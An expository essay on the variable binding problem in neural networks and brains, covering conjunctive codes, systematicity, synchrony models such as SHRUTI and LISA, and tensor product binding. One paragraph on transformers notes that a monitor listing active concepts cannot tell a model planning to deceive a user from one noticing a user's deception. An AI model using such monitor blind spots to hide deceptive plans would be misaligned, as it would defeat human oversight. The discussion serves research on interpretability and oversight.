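# The variable binding problem in cognitive science and what it implies for AI oversight

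## What variable binding is and why networks find it hard

Variable binding means recording which item currently fills which role, in a way that can change from one moment to the next and that works for new items too. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog fills the role of chaser and the cat the role of the thing chased. Someone who remembered the words but forgot who filled which role could not tell that sentence from "the cat chased the dog". The word "variable" comes from algebra, where x stands for whatever number it is assigned. *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* gives two simple examples, "x = 2" and "Charlie is my parrot". A listener who has learned nothing that links Charlie to parrots can form the link from that one sentence, and another sentence can undo it.

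People bind variables all day without effort, but it is unclear how a network of neurons could do it. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* notes that researchers have argued about this for decades.

### The red square and the blue circle

A unit in a network is a simple element, loosely modelled on a neuron, that holds a level of activity. A tiny network might have four units, one that switches on for red, one for blue, one for squares and one for circles. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle switches on all four. A picture of a blue square beside a red circle also switches on all four, so the units don't record which colour goes with which shape.

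Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Frank Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of this problem in 1961. In their own example, a red apple and a green pear produce the same activity as a green apple and a red pear. This is usually called the "superposition catastrophe". It requires at least two objects, because a red square on its own has no other object's features to be confused with.

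The binding problem arises even when each feature is a pattern over several neurons instead of a single unit. Hayworth (2012) gives an example in *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem*. Five neurons handle colour, with red as [1 0 0 0 1] and blue as [0 1 1 0 0]. Seven more handle shape, with circle as [1 1 0 0 0 0 0] and square as [0 0 0 0 1 0 1]. When a circle and a square are present, one red and one blue, the colour neurons show [1 1 1 0 1] and the shape neurons show [1 1 0 0 1 0 1], regardless of which shape is which colour. The combined colour pattern is also the code for neither red nor blue, so it is harder to tell even which colours are present.

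Sentences run into the same difficulty. Many methods for studying language models assume that a model's internal state is a vector (a list of numbers) and that this vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with "dogs jump". If dogs has the code [2.0, −0.3] and jump has [0.6, 1.8], the code for the sentence is [2.6, 1.5]. That works well enough with one noun. But suppose that cats has the code [0.5, 1.1] and chase has [−1.0, 0.4]. Then

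cats + chase + dogs = [0.5 − 1.0 + 2.0, 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.3] = [1.5, 1.2]

and "dogs chase cats" comes to [1.5, 1.2] as well, because addition ignores order. Longer vectors would not help. McCoy and colleagues list other places where the loss would matter: 4 − 7 against 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" against "if Q, then P", and a line of code that joins x to y against one that joins y to x.

An obvious fix is to give every combination its own unit, with one for "red square" and another for "blue square". Researchers call this a conjunctive code, and it works for small problems. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, study networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of twenty, where a separate unit for each number in each position would take only 120 units. They doubt that the approach could scale to language, where the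 number of combinations is enormous. A conjunctive code also fails to capture that "7 in first place" and "7 in second place" involve the same number.

### Why a computer program has no such difficulty

Variable binding is easy in a computer program, where a variable is an address in memory and its value is the pattern of bits stored there. To record that the dog is the chaser, a program copies the pattern for "dog" into the address reserved for the chaser. It can change the record later by overwriting that pattern. The copying works the same way for any content, including a newly invented word, and every later instruction that uses the chaser reads it from the same address.

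Hayworth considers a brain that uses the same method, with one set of colour and shape neurons for object 1 and another for object 2. This solves the problem in principle, but the two sets may not match. An engineer builds two memory registers so that each bit in one corresponds to a bit in the other, which makes it possible to copy and compare their contents. Brains wire themselves as they grow, and the two sets of neurons might not even contain the same number of cells, so the pattern for red in the first set could look nothing like the pattern for red in the second. A child who had learned to say "red" in response to the first pattern would have to learn it again for the second. Hayworth thinks a cleverer design can avoid this.

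Artificial networks have a related limitation. They store what they learn in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Greff and colleagues argue that in an ordinary network, the architecture and the weights largely determine where information goes, and both stay fixed once training ends. A program can send the contents of any memory address anywhere, but a network with fixed connections has no obvious way to do this. It needs some way to route information flexibly because "dog" has to reach the chaser role in one sentence and the chased role in the next.

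Binding is hard for networks, but not impossible. *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* points out that recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, can in principle compute anything a conventional computer can, including binding. That seems right, but a network does not start with a mechanism for binding, so growth or training has to produce one. The open questions are what that mechanism looks like and how often it fails.

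### Four problems with one name

The literature on "the binding problem" is confusing partly because people use the phrase for different things. Feldman (2012), announcing a review that appeared in print the following year, counted at least four distinct problems with different computational and neural requirements. Van der Velde and de Kamps (2015), in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, summarise his division:

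- General coordination: how activity spread over many brain circuits works together at all.
- Visual feature binding: how the colour, shape and motion of one object stay together.
- Variable binding: how words or ideas take up roles in a sentence or a thought.
- The unity of experience: why a person has one experience of a scene instead of a heap of separate sensations.

The red square is strictly an example of visual feature binding rather than variable binding, but it serves as the standard illustration because the logic is the same. The solutions may differ, though. Feldman did not find the visual case especially mysterious. In a passage that *A Concept-Value Network as a Brain Model* quotes, he observes that the visual system is laid out like a map of space and that the eye takes in detail one fixation at a time, so features that belong together tend to share a place and a moment. By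 contrast, *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* cites experiments in which people see the wrong combinations of colour and movement. Even if location explains most visual binding, it is not much use for "John loves Mary", because the role of lover does not correspond to a place on the retina.

Feldman's example of variable binding is a remark that his granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant. A listener who has never heard of Sonnet can immediately answer "who is brilliant?". Whatever mechanism does this must work without any earlier exposure to that name in that role.

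### Jackendoff's challenges

In 2002, the linguist Ray Jackendoff set out four challenges that any theory of how neurons bind must meet to account for language. Gayler goes through them in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The first two use the same example sentence, "The little star's beside a big star."

The first difficulty is the size of the structures that language requires. Discussions of vision usually involve two objects and a few features. Jackendoff's diagram of a single sentence covers its sounds, grammar, meaning and spatial layout, and Gayler counts roughly 130 elements in it and 160 relations between them. Most sentences are also new to the listener, who has to build the whole structure in the time it takes to hear it. That rules out any mechanism that needs long training for each new combination.

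Jackendoff calls the second challenge "the problem of 2". The sentence contains two stars, but a network that represents a star by switching on a pattern cannot represent a second star by switching on the same pattern again. In the additive code, star + star = 2 × star, which is a stronger version of the same pattern rather than a representation of two stars. Attaching a feature to each star only partly helps. In the simplest scheme that Gayler considers, a little star and a red star together get the same code as one star that is both little and red.

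The third challenge is variables themselves. A rule of grammar has open slots, and each slot accepts any item of the right type, including one the speaker learned yesterday. The fourth is memory. People can hold a sentence in mind for a few seconds and can also store it for years, and Jackendoff argues that both kinds of memory must contain the same structure. Network models usually treat short-term memory as activity in units and long-term memory as changed connections, which are very different. Connections also normally change slowly, yet a person can remember a sentence after hearing it once.

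### Systematicity

The most influential argument about networks and structure predates Jackendoff's list. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links. Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a traveller who learned the first sentence from a phrase book may have no idea how to say the second.

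Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is to be expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, but it would be a coincidence that needs explaining if each thought were a single unstructured item. They conclude that mental representations have parts and an arrangement, much as sentences do. They extend the claim to animals without language, though they acknowledge that this is a conjecture. They suspect that no animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle and yet be unable to learn the reverse.

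They also explain why conjunctive codes, which use one unit for each combination of a person and a role, don't solve the binding problem. Suppose a network has units such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient", where the agent does the loving or hating and the patient receives it. Then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as one for "agent who loves Mary", would distinguish these sentences, but the number of units would start to approach the number of sentences. Van der Velde and de Kamps cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller of about 10<sup>20</sup> English sentences of twenty words or fewer, which is roughly 100 times the age of the universe in seconds.

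Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can have structured representations, since it can imitate a conventional computer. They objected that such a network is only the hardware, and that the old symbolic theory is still the correct theory of the mind. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma: a connectionist who cannot explain systematicity has an inadequate theory, and one who explains it by building a symbol system has no alternative to the symbolic theory. The second half matters only to someone who wants to replace the symbolic theory. If the aim is just to know whether a brain or a language model keeps track of who did what, a network that implements a symbol system would be good news. The first half applies to everyone, and the theories of binding by timing, by multiplying vectors and by special connections are all attempts to explain systematicity.

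### Language models and how researchers look inside them

Current language models are transformers, which differ from the networks of 1988 in ways that matter here. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is there. By the last layer, it contains the model's prediction of the next token, which a fixed matrix converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

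Information moves from one token to another through attention, which works like a lookup. From the residual stream at position *i* the model computes a query vector *q*<sub>i</sub>. From each position *j*, up to and including *i*, it computes a key *k*<sub>j</sub> and a value *v*<sub>j</sub>. It then compares the query with all the keys and adds a blend of the values to the residual stream at position *i*:

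blend at *i* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>, where *a*<sub>ij</sub> = softmax<sub>j</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*)

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. If one key matches the query much better than the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that key's position, and the model in effect copies the value from there.

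The complaint about fixed routing is weaker for transformers. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the attention weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> depend on the text, so information can take a different path in every sentence. This gives a transformer something closer to a memory address than older networks had. But training may not lead the network to use attention this way, or to do so reliably when a text mentions twenty people instead of two.

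To find out, researchers examine the model's internal vectors, mostly in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a vector. The common linear kind computes *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the model's vector and *W* and *b* are learned during the probe's training. Zhang and McCoy, for example, train probes to identify the subject, verb or object of sentences like "the actor will see the chef". A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the vector, but not that the model uses it, and a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the answer itself. One precaution is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of concepts.

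An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. The researcher changes the vector while the model runs and watches what happens to the output. If editing the vector for "the dog chased the cat" makes the model answer "the cat" when asked who did the chasing, the edited part probably had something to do with the model's record of roles. This isn't certain, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model. Dawlah and colleagues therefore compare each change with others of the same size, including one in a random direction and one along a direction fitted for someone who does not appear in the sentence.

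Roles matter for oversight, the checks by which people, or tools acting for them, find out what an AI system is doing and correct it. One proposed tool is a monitor that lists the concepts active inside a model before it produces any output. The concepts model, user, plan and deceive are involved both when the model plans to deceive the user and when the user plans to deceive the model. In the first case, someone should stop the model. In the second, the model may be correctly noticing that a user is trying to trick it. A person who sees only the four concepts can't tell which is happening.

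## The view that the brain binds by timing

A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show how they go together, and a list of the neurons active in a brain has the same gap. One of the oldest proposals is that the brain binds by timing, so that neurons coding parts of one thing fire at the same time and neurons coding another thing fire at other times. The psychologist Peter Milner suggested a version of this in 1974, and von der Malsburg (1981) built a general theory on it in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*.

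Von der Malsburg objected that the brain theory of the time had no way to express a relation between two active cells, such as that both stand for parts of the same object. He proposed that the fine timing of the cells' signals expresses it. In his theory, timing also determines which cells can influence one another at a given moment. A synapse, the contact through which one neuron affects another, quickly switches to a conducting state when the signals on its two sides are correlated and to a non-conducting state when they are not.

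### The red square in time slots

For example, suppose the activity of the four-unit network for red, blue, square and circle repeats every 25 milliseconds, or 40 times a second, and each unit fires one short burst per cycle.

| Part of the cycle | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | red, square | blue, square |
| 12–17 ms | blue, circle | red, circle |

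All four units fire equally often in both scenes. A neuron that added up its input over a tenth of a second would receive the same total in each case, but a neuron that responds only when two inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other could respond differently to the two scenes. The network needs no extra unit for "red square", and it can represent a green triangle the first time one appears if it has units for green and for triangles.

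The scheme does not explain what process puts red and square into the same slot, or what other process reads the slots. Most of the later objections concern one of these two gaps.

### The recordings from cat visual cortex

The hypothesis had little direct evidence until the end of the 1980s, when Wolf Singer's group in Frankfurt recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. The group had already found that neighbouring neurons often fire in a rhythm of 40 to 60 cycles a second. In *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization*, Gray, König and colleagues (1989) asked whether neurons further apart share that rhythm, and whether this sharing depends on what the cat is shown.

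In their best-known example, the two recording sites were 7 millimetres apart, and the neurons at each site responded to a different patch of the visual field. The experimenters moved bars of light across the two patches. The sites did not synchronise when two separate bars moved in opposite directions, synchronised weakly when the two bars moved in the same direction, and synchronised strongly when one long bar swept across both patches. The average delay between the sites was zero.

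Each patch contained a moving bar in all three cases, so the difference in synchrony must come from something beyond the patch itself, as the hypothesis predicts. But the long bar also crossed the gap between the patches and stimulated neurons between the two sites. Those neurons could have linked the sites whether or not the cat's brain treated the bar as one object. The cat was also anaesthetised, so it could not show what it perceived. And the experiment tested how parts of a contour go together, which is quite different from joining a colour to a shape, and even more so from joining a person to a role. In a lecture some years later, Engel, one of the 1989 team, argued more broadly that brain activity is spread over many cells, so a brain dealing with several objects at once has to mark which cells are currently working on the same one.

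Experiments on people tried to impose the timing from outside, using flickering displays. *Synchronous Information Presented in 40-HZ Flicker Enhances Visual Feature Binding* describes one in which observers watched a grid of flickering crosses, where the crosses at the corners of a square flashed together. When the grid flickered at 40 cycles a second, the synchronized flashes helped observers detect a square that appeared in the same place afterwards, although they had not noticed the first square. Kiper, Gegenfurtner and Movshon flickered parts of a texture in and out of step in 1996 and found no effect on how well people separated its regions. Both results are weak evidence about binding by timing, because a flickering screen gives only crude control over the timing of neurons in the cortex.

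### SHRUTI: passing a time slot along a rule

If timing can bind red to square, it could also bind John to the role of lover. Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde used timing to explain inferences that people make without noticing, such as that Mary owns a book once John has given it to her. They described their system in a 1989 technical report, *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, and a 1993 article of the same title made it widely known as SHRUTI.

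SHRUTI has a node for each person or thing and a node for each role. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the node for John fires in step with "giver", Mary with "recipient" and the book with "thing given", so the sentence takes up three time slots. The rule "if x gives y a z, then y owns z" consists of fixed connections, one from "recipient" to "owner" and one from "thing given" to "thing owned". Since "recipient" is firing in Mary's slot, "owner" starts to fire in that slot too, and "thing owned" starts to fire in the book's slot in the same way. The network now represents that Mary owns the book, although no connection runs between "Mary" and "owner".

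Binding by timing is an answer to the complaint that networks with fixed wiring cannot send information where it is needed. The wiring carries whatever is in a role's time slot, so the same rule can apply to anyone. In *Rules and Variables in Neural Nets*, Ajjanagadde and Shastri describe this as rhythmic patterns spreading through the network. They wanted a system that could hold millions of facts and rules and still draw an inference in a few hundred milliseconds, as people seem to.

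SHRUTI's binding by timing allows only a restricted kind of logic. *Reasoning with Limited Unification in a Connectionist Rule-Based System* argues that this way of binding variables fundamentally limits unification, the step in which a logical system works out what two expressions must have in common to match. SHRUTI also gives each concept a single node, so nothing in the node for "love" shows that loving is more like liking than like selling.

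### How LISA holds "John loves Mary"

John Hummel and Keith Holyoak wanted a model that captured similarity of meaning as well as structure. Their model, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), simulates how people find and use analogies. Hummel and Holyoak (1997) introduced it, and *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (Hummel and Holyoak, 2003) gives an overview of the later version.

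In LISA, a fact in long-term memory is a small tree of units. The top unit stands for the whole proposition, such as "John loves Mary". Two units below it stand for the role bindings, John as lover and Mary as beloved. Each of these connects to a unit for the person and a unit for the role. The person and role units connect to semantic units at the bottom, which all facts share. John connects to human, adult and male, Mary to human, adult and female, and the lover role to features such as being an actor and having an emotion.

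When LISA thinks of the fact, the following happens:

1. The proposition unit becomes active and excites both binding units.
2. The two binding units inhibit each other, so only one can fire at a time. Suppose that John-as-lover goes first.
3. It activates the units for John and for lover, and these activate their semantic units. Human, adult, male, actor and the rest fire together.
4. When that burst ends, Mary-as-beloved takes its turn, and the features of Mary fire together with those of the beloved role.
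5. The two patterns keep alternating for as long as the fact stays in working memory.

"Mary loves John" uses the same semantic units, but Mary's features now fire with those of the lover role, and John's fire with those of the beloved role. The units for "human" and "adult" fire in both time slots in either sentence, but the other units active in each slot distinguish John from Mary.

Hummel and Holyoak care about reusing the same units because inferences depend on it. Suppose John loves Mary and Mary loves Sam. A person can guess that John will be jealous of Sam, but only by recognising that the Mary whom John loves is the Mary who loves Sam. If a network used unrelated sets of units for Mary as beloved and Mary as lover, it would in effect represent John as loving one person and someone else as loving Sam.

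Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, put this mathematically. Firing two patterns together amounts to adding their vectors. Take a role vector *r* and a filler vector *f*, both of length 1, and assume that roles and fillers use different units. The similarity between one binding and another, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is then

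cos(*r* + *f*, *r*′ + *f*′) = (*r*·*r*′ + *f*·*f*′) / 2

If Bill walks in one fact and eats in another, and the two roles have nothing in common, the first term is 0, the second is 1 because both facts are about Bill, and the similarity is 0.5. A code that multiplies the role by the filler gives a similarity of 0 for the same two facts.

They also tested whether LISA could apply a rule to new items. They gave it the rule that the output is the same as the input, using a variable X that had no features, and then gave it the input "flower". LISA gave "flower" as the output, and it could also learn the rule itself from one or two examples. They acknowledge that they supplied the concepts of input and output, which a person would have to find. Binding again depends only partly on timing. "Flower" and "input" fire together, but LISA records that "flower" is the current value of X by strengthening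 a connection between the units for "flower" and X.

A pattern of firing disappears when the firing stops, so LISA uses conjunctive units for long-term memory, such as the one for "John as lover". It creates these units when it has to store a fact, so it does not need one for every possible combination in advance. Hummel and Holyoak think this division between firing patterns and stored units fits patients with severe amnesia, who can lose the ability to store new facts without a catastrophic loss of reasoning.

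### Why only a few bindings fit

A cycle has room for only so many slots. Hummel and Holyoak reason that the number of groups that can take turns is proportional to the time between one burst of a group and its next, divided by the length of a burst. With *T* for the cycle and *w* for the burst,

*N* ≈ *T* / *w*

At 40 cycles a second, *T* is 25 milliseconds, which leaves room for five bursts of 5 milliseconds or six of 4 milliseconds. At 60 cycles a second, *T* is about 17 milliseconds, and only four bursts of 4 milliseconds fit. These figures are illustrative, but they agree with Hummel and Holyoak's estimate of four to six, based on recordings from the visual systems of cats and monkeys. "John loves Mary" takes up two slots, so LISA can hold two or three such facts at once. It has to process a longer problem in pieces, and the order of the pieces affects whether it finds the right answer.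 LISA cannot yet determine when two facts need to be processed together, so the experimenters have to specify this.

The limit is weaker evidence for synchrony than it looks, although it follows from the mechanism and is close to the four or five bindings that Hummel and Holyoak cite for human working memory. A slightly different frequency or burst length would give three or eight, and Hummel and Holyoak say that any realistic scheme with temporary tags will run out of them. They also say they are committed only to some temporary tag that is independent of how active a unit is, which need not be synchrony.

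A second restriction is that timing can't keep the parts of an embedded sentence separate while also binding the whole sentence to a role. In "Sam believes that John loves Mary", John-as-lover has to fire at a different time from Mary-as-beloved, but both would have to fire at the same time as the role "what is believed", because Sam believes the whole of "John loves Mary". LISA avoids this conflict by using the proposition unit to stand in for the embedded sentence and processing one level at a time. SHRUTI can put several roles into a single time slot without confusion, but only because each role has its own node. If roles were represented by overlapping features instead, John as someone who loves and John as someone whom Sam hates would blend.

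A later paper, *A neurocomputational system for relational reasoning*, by Knowlton, Morrison and colleagues, connects LISA to evidence that gamma and theta rhythms help the prefrontal cortex communicate with the regions at the back of the brain that store information. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues extended LISA and a related model, DORA, to explain how people apply what they have learned to a new domain. In DORA a role fires just before its filler instead of at the same moment, so the exact timing code is unsettled even among models closely related to LISA.

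Hummel and Holyoak also describe a test of patients with frontal lobe damage, who did badly on analogies such as "black is to white as noisy is to…" when the wrong answer, "noisier", was the more strongly associated word. LISA reproduced the pattern when the modellers slowed its rapid learning and weakened its inhibition. They did not have to disturb its timing, so the simulation's success is not evidence that brains bind by synchrony.

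### Who sets the timing, and who reads it?

Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon published the best-known critique, *Synchrony Unbound*, in 1999. They objected that synchrony would at most be a sign that binding had taken place. A brain must work out that the redness belongs to the square before it can make the neurons for red and square fire together, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how it works this out. They also found it odd to look for binding in the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds to a tiny patch of the scene, since deciding what belongs to one object often requires knowledge of the whole. Damage to the parietal lobe, which handles a much later stage of visual processing, can leave people unable to combine features correctly.

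The first point applies less to sentences. In "John loves Mary", grammar determines who fills which role, and timing would only have to store the result.

They also doubted that neurons could read the code. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs. If 3,000 of them each fire ten times a second, 30 spikes arrive every millisecond, and many will coincide by accident. A neuron that responded to coincidences would have trouble distinguishing the meaningful ones from the accidental ones.

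*Synchrony in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that reading out synchrony brings back the conjunctive code that synchrony was supposed to replace. Some unit has to respond when "John" and "lover" fire together, and a unit that detects this particular coincidence is a unit for the combination "John as lover". This seems a fair description of LISA's binding units. Hummel and Holyoak concede that those units violate the independence of role and filler, but answer that the units for people, roles and features do not. Role and filler therefore stay independent in the representation of meaning, but the model still has to build a new conjunctive unit whenever it stores a new fact.

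### Experiments that separated synchrony from perception

Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner tested the hypothesis in 2003 with plaids, patterns made of two overlaid striped gratings. With nearly the same gratings, people see either one patterned surface moving in a single direction or two transparent surfaces sliding over one another, depending on the brightness of the places where the stripes cross. Thiele and Stoner recorded from pairs of neurons in awake monkeys, in area MT, a region of the visual cortex that handles motion. If synchrony marks the parts of one object, the neurons should synchronize more when the plaid appears as a single surface, but they synchronized significantly less. The directions of motion to which the neurons responded did change in line with what people see.

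Pieter Roelfsema, Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse reported a second failure in 2004. Their monkeys saw two curves and had to follow one of them mentally from end to end, which requires grouping its segments and excluding those of the other curve. Synchrony between neurons in the primary visual cortex did not depend on whether they were responding to the same curve, but their average firing rate did. The same laboratory had shown in 1998 that neurons respond more strongly to segments of the curve that the monkey is tracing.

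Roelfsema developed an alternative from results like these and set it out in full in 2023 in *Solving the binding problem*. On this view, the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to one object. When someone attends to the red square, the neurons for red and for square become more active than those for blue and circle. The increase spreads step by step through the network, from one feature of the object to the others. Only one object at a time can have the raised rates, so the brain cannot bind the blue circle in this way until attention moves to it. Features outside attention stay unbound, except for combinations that have neurons of their own.

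Both theories in effect have objects take turns. In LISA, a turn lasts a few milliseconds and several objects fit into one cycle, so the system can hold them more or less at once. In the firing-rate theory, a turn lasts as long as attention stays on the object. That is plausible for looking at a scene but harder to apply to "John loves Mary", where a listener who shifts attention from John to Mary must still keep track of John's role. The firing-rate theory needs some other form of memory to do this, and the evidence for the theory comes from vision.

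Using activity to mark what belongs together also has a problem, which Hummel and Holyoak pointed out in 1997. A neuron's level of activity already carries information, such as how bright something is or how sure the system is that it is there. If activity also marks what belongs together, an attended faint red square and an unattended vivid blue circle might produce the same level of activity. Roelfsema's recordings suggest a partial answer. The extra activity appears well after the neuron's first response to the picture, so a brain could in principle use timing to tell the extra activity from the first response.

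### What defenders of synchrony can still point to

In 2000, Miguel Castelo-Branco and colleagues, working with Singer, had shown cats patterns similar to those in the plaid experiment and found more synchrony when the two gratings formed one surface, as the hypothesis predicts. The two studies differed in species and in the brain areas they examined, and nobody has fully explained why their results conflict. The conflict shows at least that synchrony is not a general mark of visual grouping.

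Many researchers have moved to a more modest claim. Pascal Fries proposed in 2005 that two brain areas exchange information most effectively when their rhythms line up, because each then receives signals when it is ready to respond. His proposal gives timing a role in routing signals between areas without making it the code for what belongs to what. This claim is also disputed. Marius Schneider and colleagues, in Martin Vinck's group, showed in 2021 that one area's rhythm will appear in another simply because the first sends signals to it. In that case, the alignment is a by-product of communication. Von der Malsburg's own view has changed too. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018), he describes the neural code as made of structured network fragments formed by self-organisation, which emphasises patterns of connection.

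The best recent evidence for this view comes from a 2024 study by Jacob Garrett, Eric Halgren and colleagues of patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. While the patients read words and made decisions about their meaning, bursts of rhythmic activity at about 90 cycles a second, each lasting about a tenth of a second, occurred together in brain areas for word forms, meaning and response. The bursts occurred together more often when the task required those areas to combine their information, and more often before correct answers. They were in step even between areas more than 12 centimetres apart.

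This shows that distant areas synchronise when a person puts a word's form and meaning together, but not that the brain holds two bindings apart in different time slots, as "the dog chased the cat" would require. If anything, the frequency makes that harder to imagine. At 90 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 11 milliseconds, so only two or three bursts of 4 milliseconds would fit. An experiment could settle the matter by comparing sentences with the same words in opposite roles and checking whether the timing of the neural activity for "dog" differs between them.

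### Networks of artificial oscillators

Engineers can test whether synchrony would be useful, whatever the brain does. Takeru Miyato, Sindy Löwe and colleagues (2025) built networks out of what they call artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons, after a standard model of how oscillators fall into step. In its simplest form, each oscillator *i* has a phase θ<sub>i</sub>, its position in the cycle, which changes at the rate

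dθ<sub>i</sub>/dt = ω<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *K*<sub>ij</sub> sin(θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here ω<sub>i</sub> is oscillator *i*'s own speed, and *K*<sub>ij</sub> sets how strongly oscillator *j* pulls oscillator *i* towards *j*'s phase, or pushes it away if the number is negative. Miyato and colleagues replaced the single phase with a direction in several dimensions and let training set the strengths. Their networks got better at picking out objects in images without labels and at resisting images altered to fool them, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They also solved Sudoku puzzles harder than those in their training, and did better when the oscillators had more time to settle. Sabine Muzellec and colleagues (2025) added a similar process to image classifiers and found that it helped with overlapping handwritten digits, where the strokes of one digit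 have to be separated from those of another. These results are good evidence that synchrony can group the parts of an image, but none of the tasks involves working out who did what to whom. Today's language models also differ from these networks, since transformers have no firing times and would have to mark bindings some other way.

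## The view that binding is multiplication of vectors

A network without firing times can bind fillers to roles by multiplying vectors. Each role and each filler has a vector, and the network multiplies each role's vector by its filler's before adding the products. The sum therefore depends on which filler went with which role. Smolensky (1990) worked this out in detail in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He began it as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism, and he wanted a code in which both roles and fillers are patterns spread over many units.

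The multiplication he uses is the tensor product, written ⊗. For two ordinary vectors, it produces a grid of numbers (a matrix) in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of the filler times the *j*th number of the role. The code for a whole structure, called a tensor product representation, is the sum of these matrices:

*S* = *f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …

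### Cats and dogs again

Let cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences below, so the example leaves it out. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

"cat chases dog" = cat ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

"dog chases cat" = dog ⊗ subject + cat ⊗ object = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

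Adding the two animals without multiplying would give (1, 1) both times.

The network retrieves the chaser by multiplying the matrix by a vector that picks out the subject, here (1, 0). Multiplying this vector with each row of the first matrix gives (1, 0), which is cat, and the second matrix gives (0, 1), which is dog. This operation, called unbinding, also works in the other direction, since multiplying by the vector for cat returns the cat's role.

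In this example, each entry of the matrix stands for one combination, such as cat as subject, so the code is a conjunctive code. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data were special cases of his. One was the code in NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce written English and had a separate input unit for each letter in each of seven positions. In general, fillers and roles can be any patterns of activity, so a fixed set of units can represent a new filler without an extra unit.

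### When the roles overlap

A network that learned its own role vectors might not make them perpendicular, because subjects and objects have a lot in common. Suppose that subject is still (1, 0) but object is (0.6, 0.8). Then

"cat chases dog" = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0.6 0.8] = [1 0; 0.6 0.8]

Reading this matrix with the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is cat + 0.6 dog. The unwanted dog component is called crosstalk. Reading with (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 from the first row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 from the second, so the answer is (1, 0), exactly cat. The corresponding vector for the object, (0, 1.25), returns exactly dog.

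The vector (1, −0.75) works because its product with the subject vector is 1 and its product with the object vector is 0. In general, if *u*<sub>j</sub> gives 1 with role *j* and 0 with every other role, then

*S* *u*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> (*r*<sub>i</sub> · *u*<sub>j</sub>) = *f*<sub>j</sub>

Smolensky proves that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), even if they aren't perpendicular. If the network instead reads role *j* with the role vector *r*<sub>j</sub> itself, the crosstalk from role *i*, relative to the right filler, is *r*<sub>i</sub> · *r*<sub>j</sub> divided by *r*<sub>j</sub> · *r*<sub>j</sub>, which is 0.6 in the example.

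Exact reading makes the network more sensitive to noise. The vector (1, −0.75) has a length of 1.25, so it amplifies random noise in the matrix by a quarter. If the object vector were (0.96, 0.28), much closer to the subject vector, the unbinding vector would be about (1, −3.43), and the noise would grow by a factor of 3.6. Roles that closely resemble each other can be separated without noise, but they would be easy to confuse in a network with noisy neurons.

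Overlap has an advantage too. The similarity between two bindings is the product of two similarities:

cos(*f* ⊗ *r*, *f*′ ⊗ *r*′) = cos(*f*, *f*′) × cos(*r*, *r*′)

Holyoak and Hummel objected that multiplication gives the cat as chaser and the same cat as the one chased a similarity of 0. This is true when the roles are perpendicular, but with the overlapping roles the similarity is 0.6. A network can therefore avoid the problem by using overlapping roles, if it can tolerate some extra noise.

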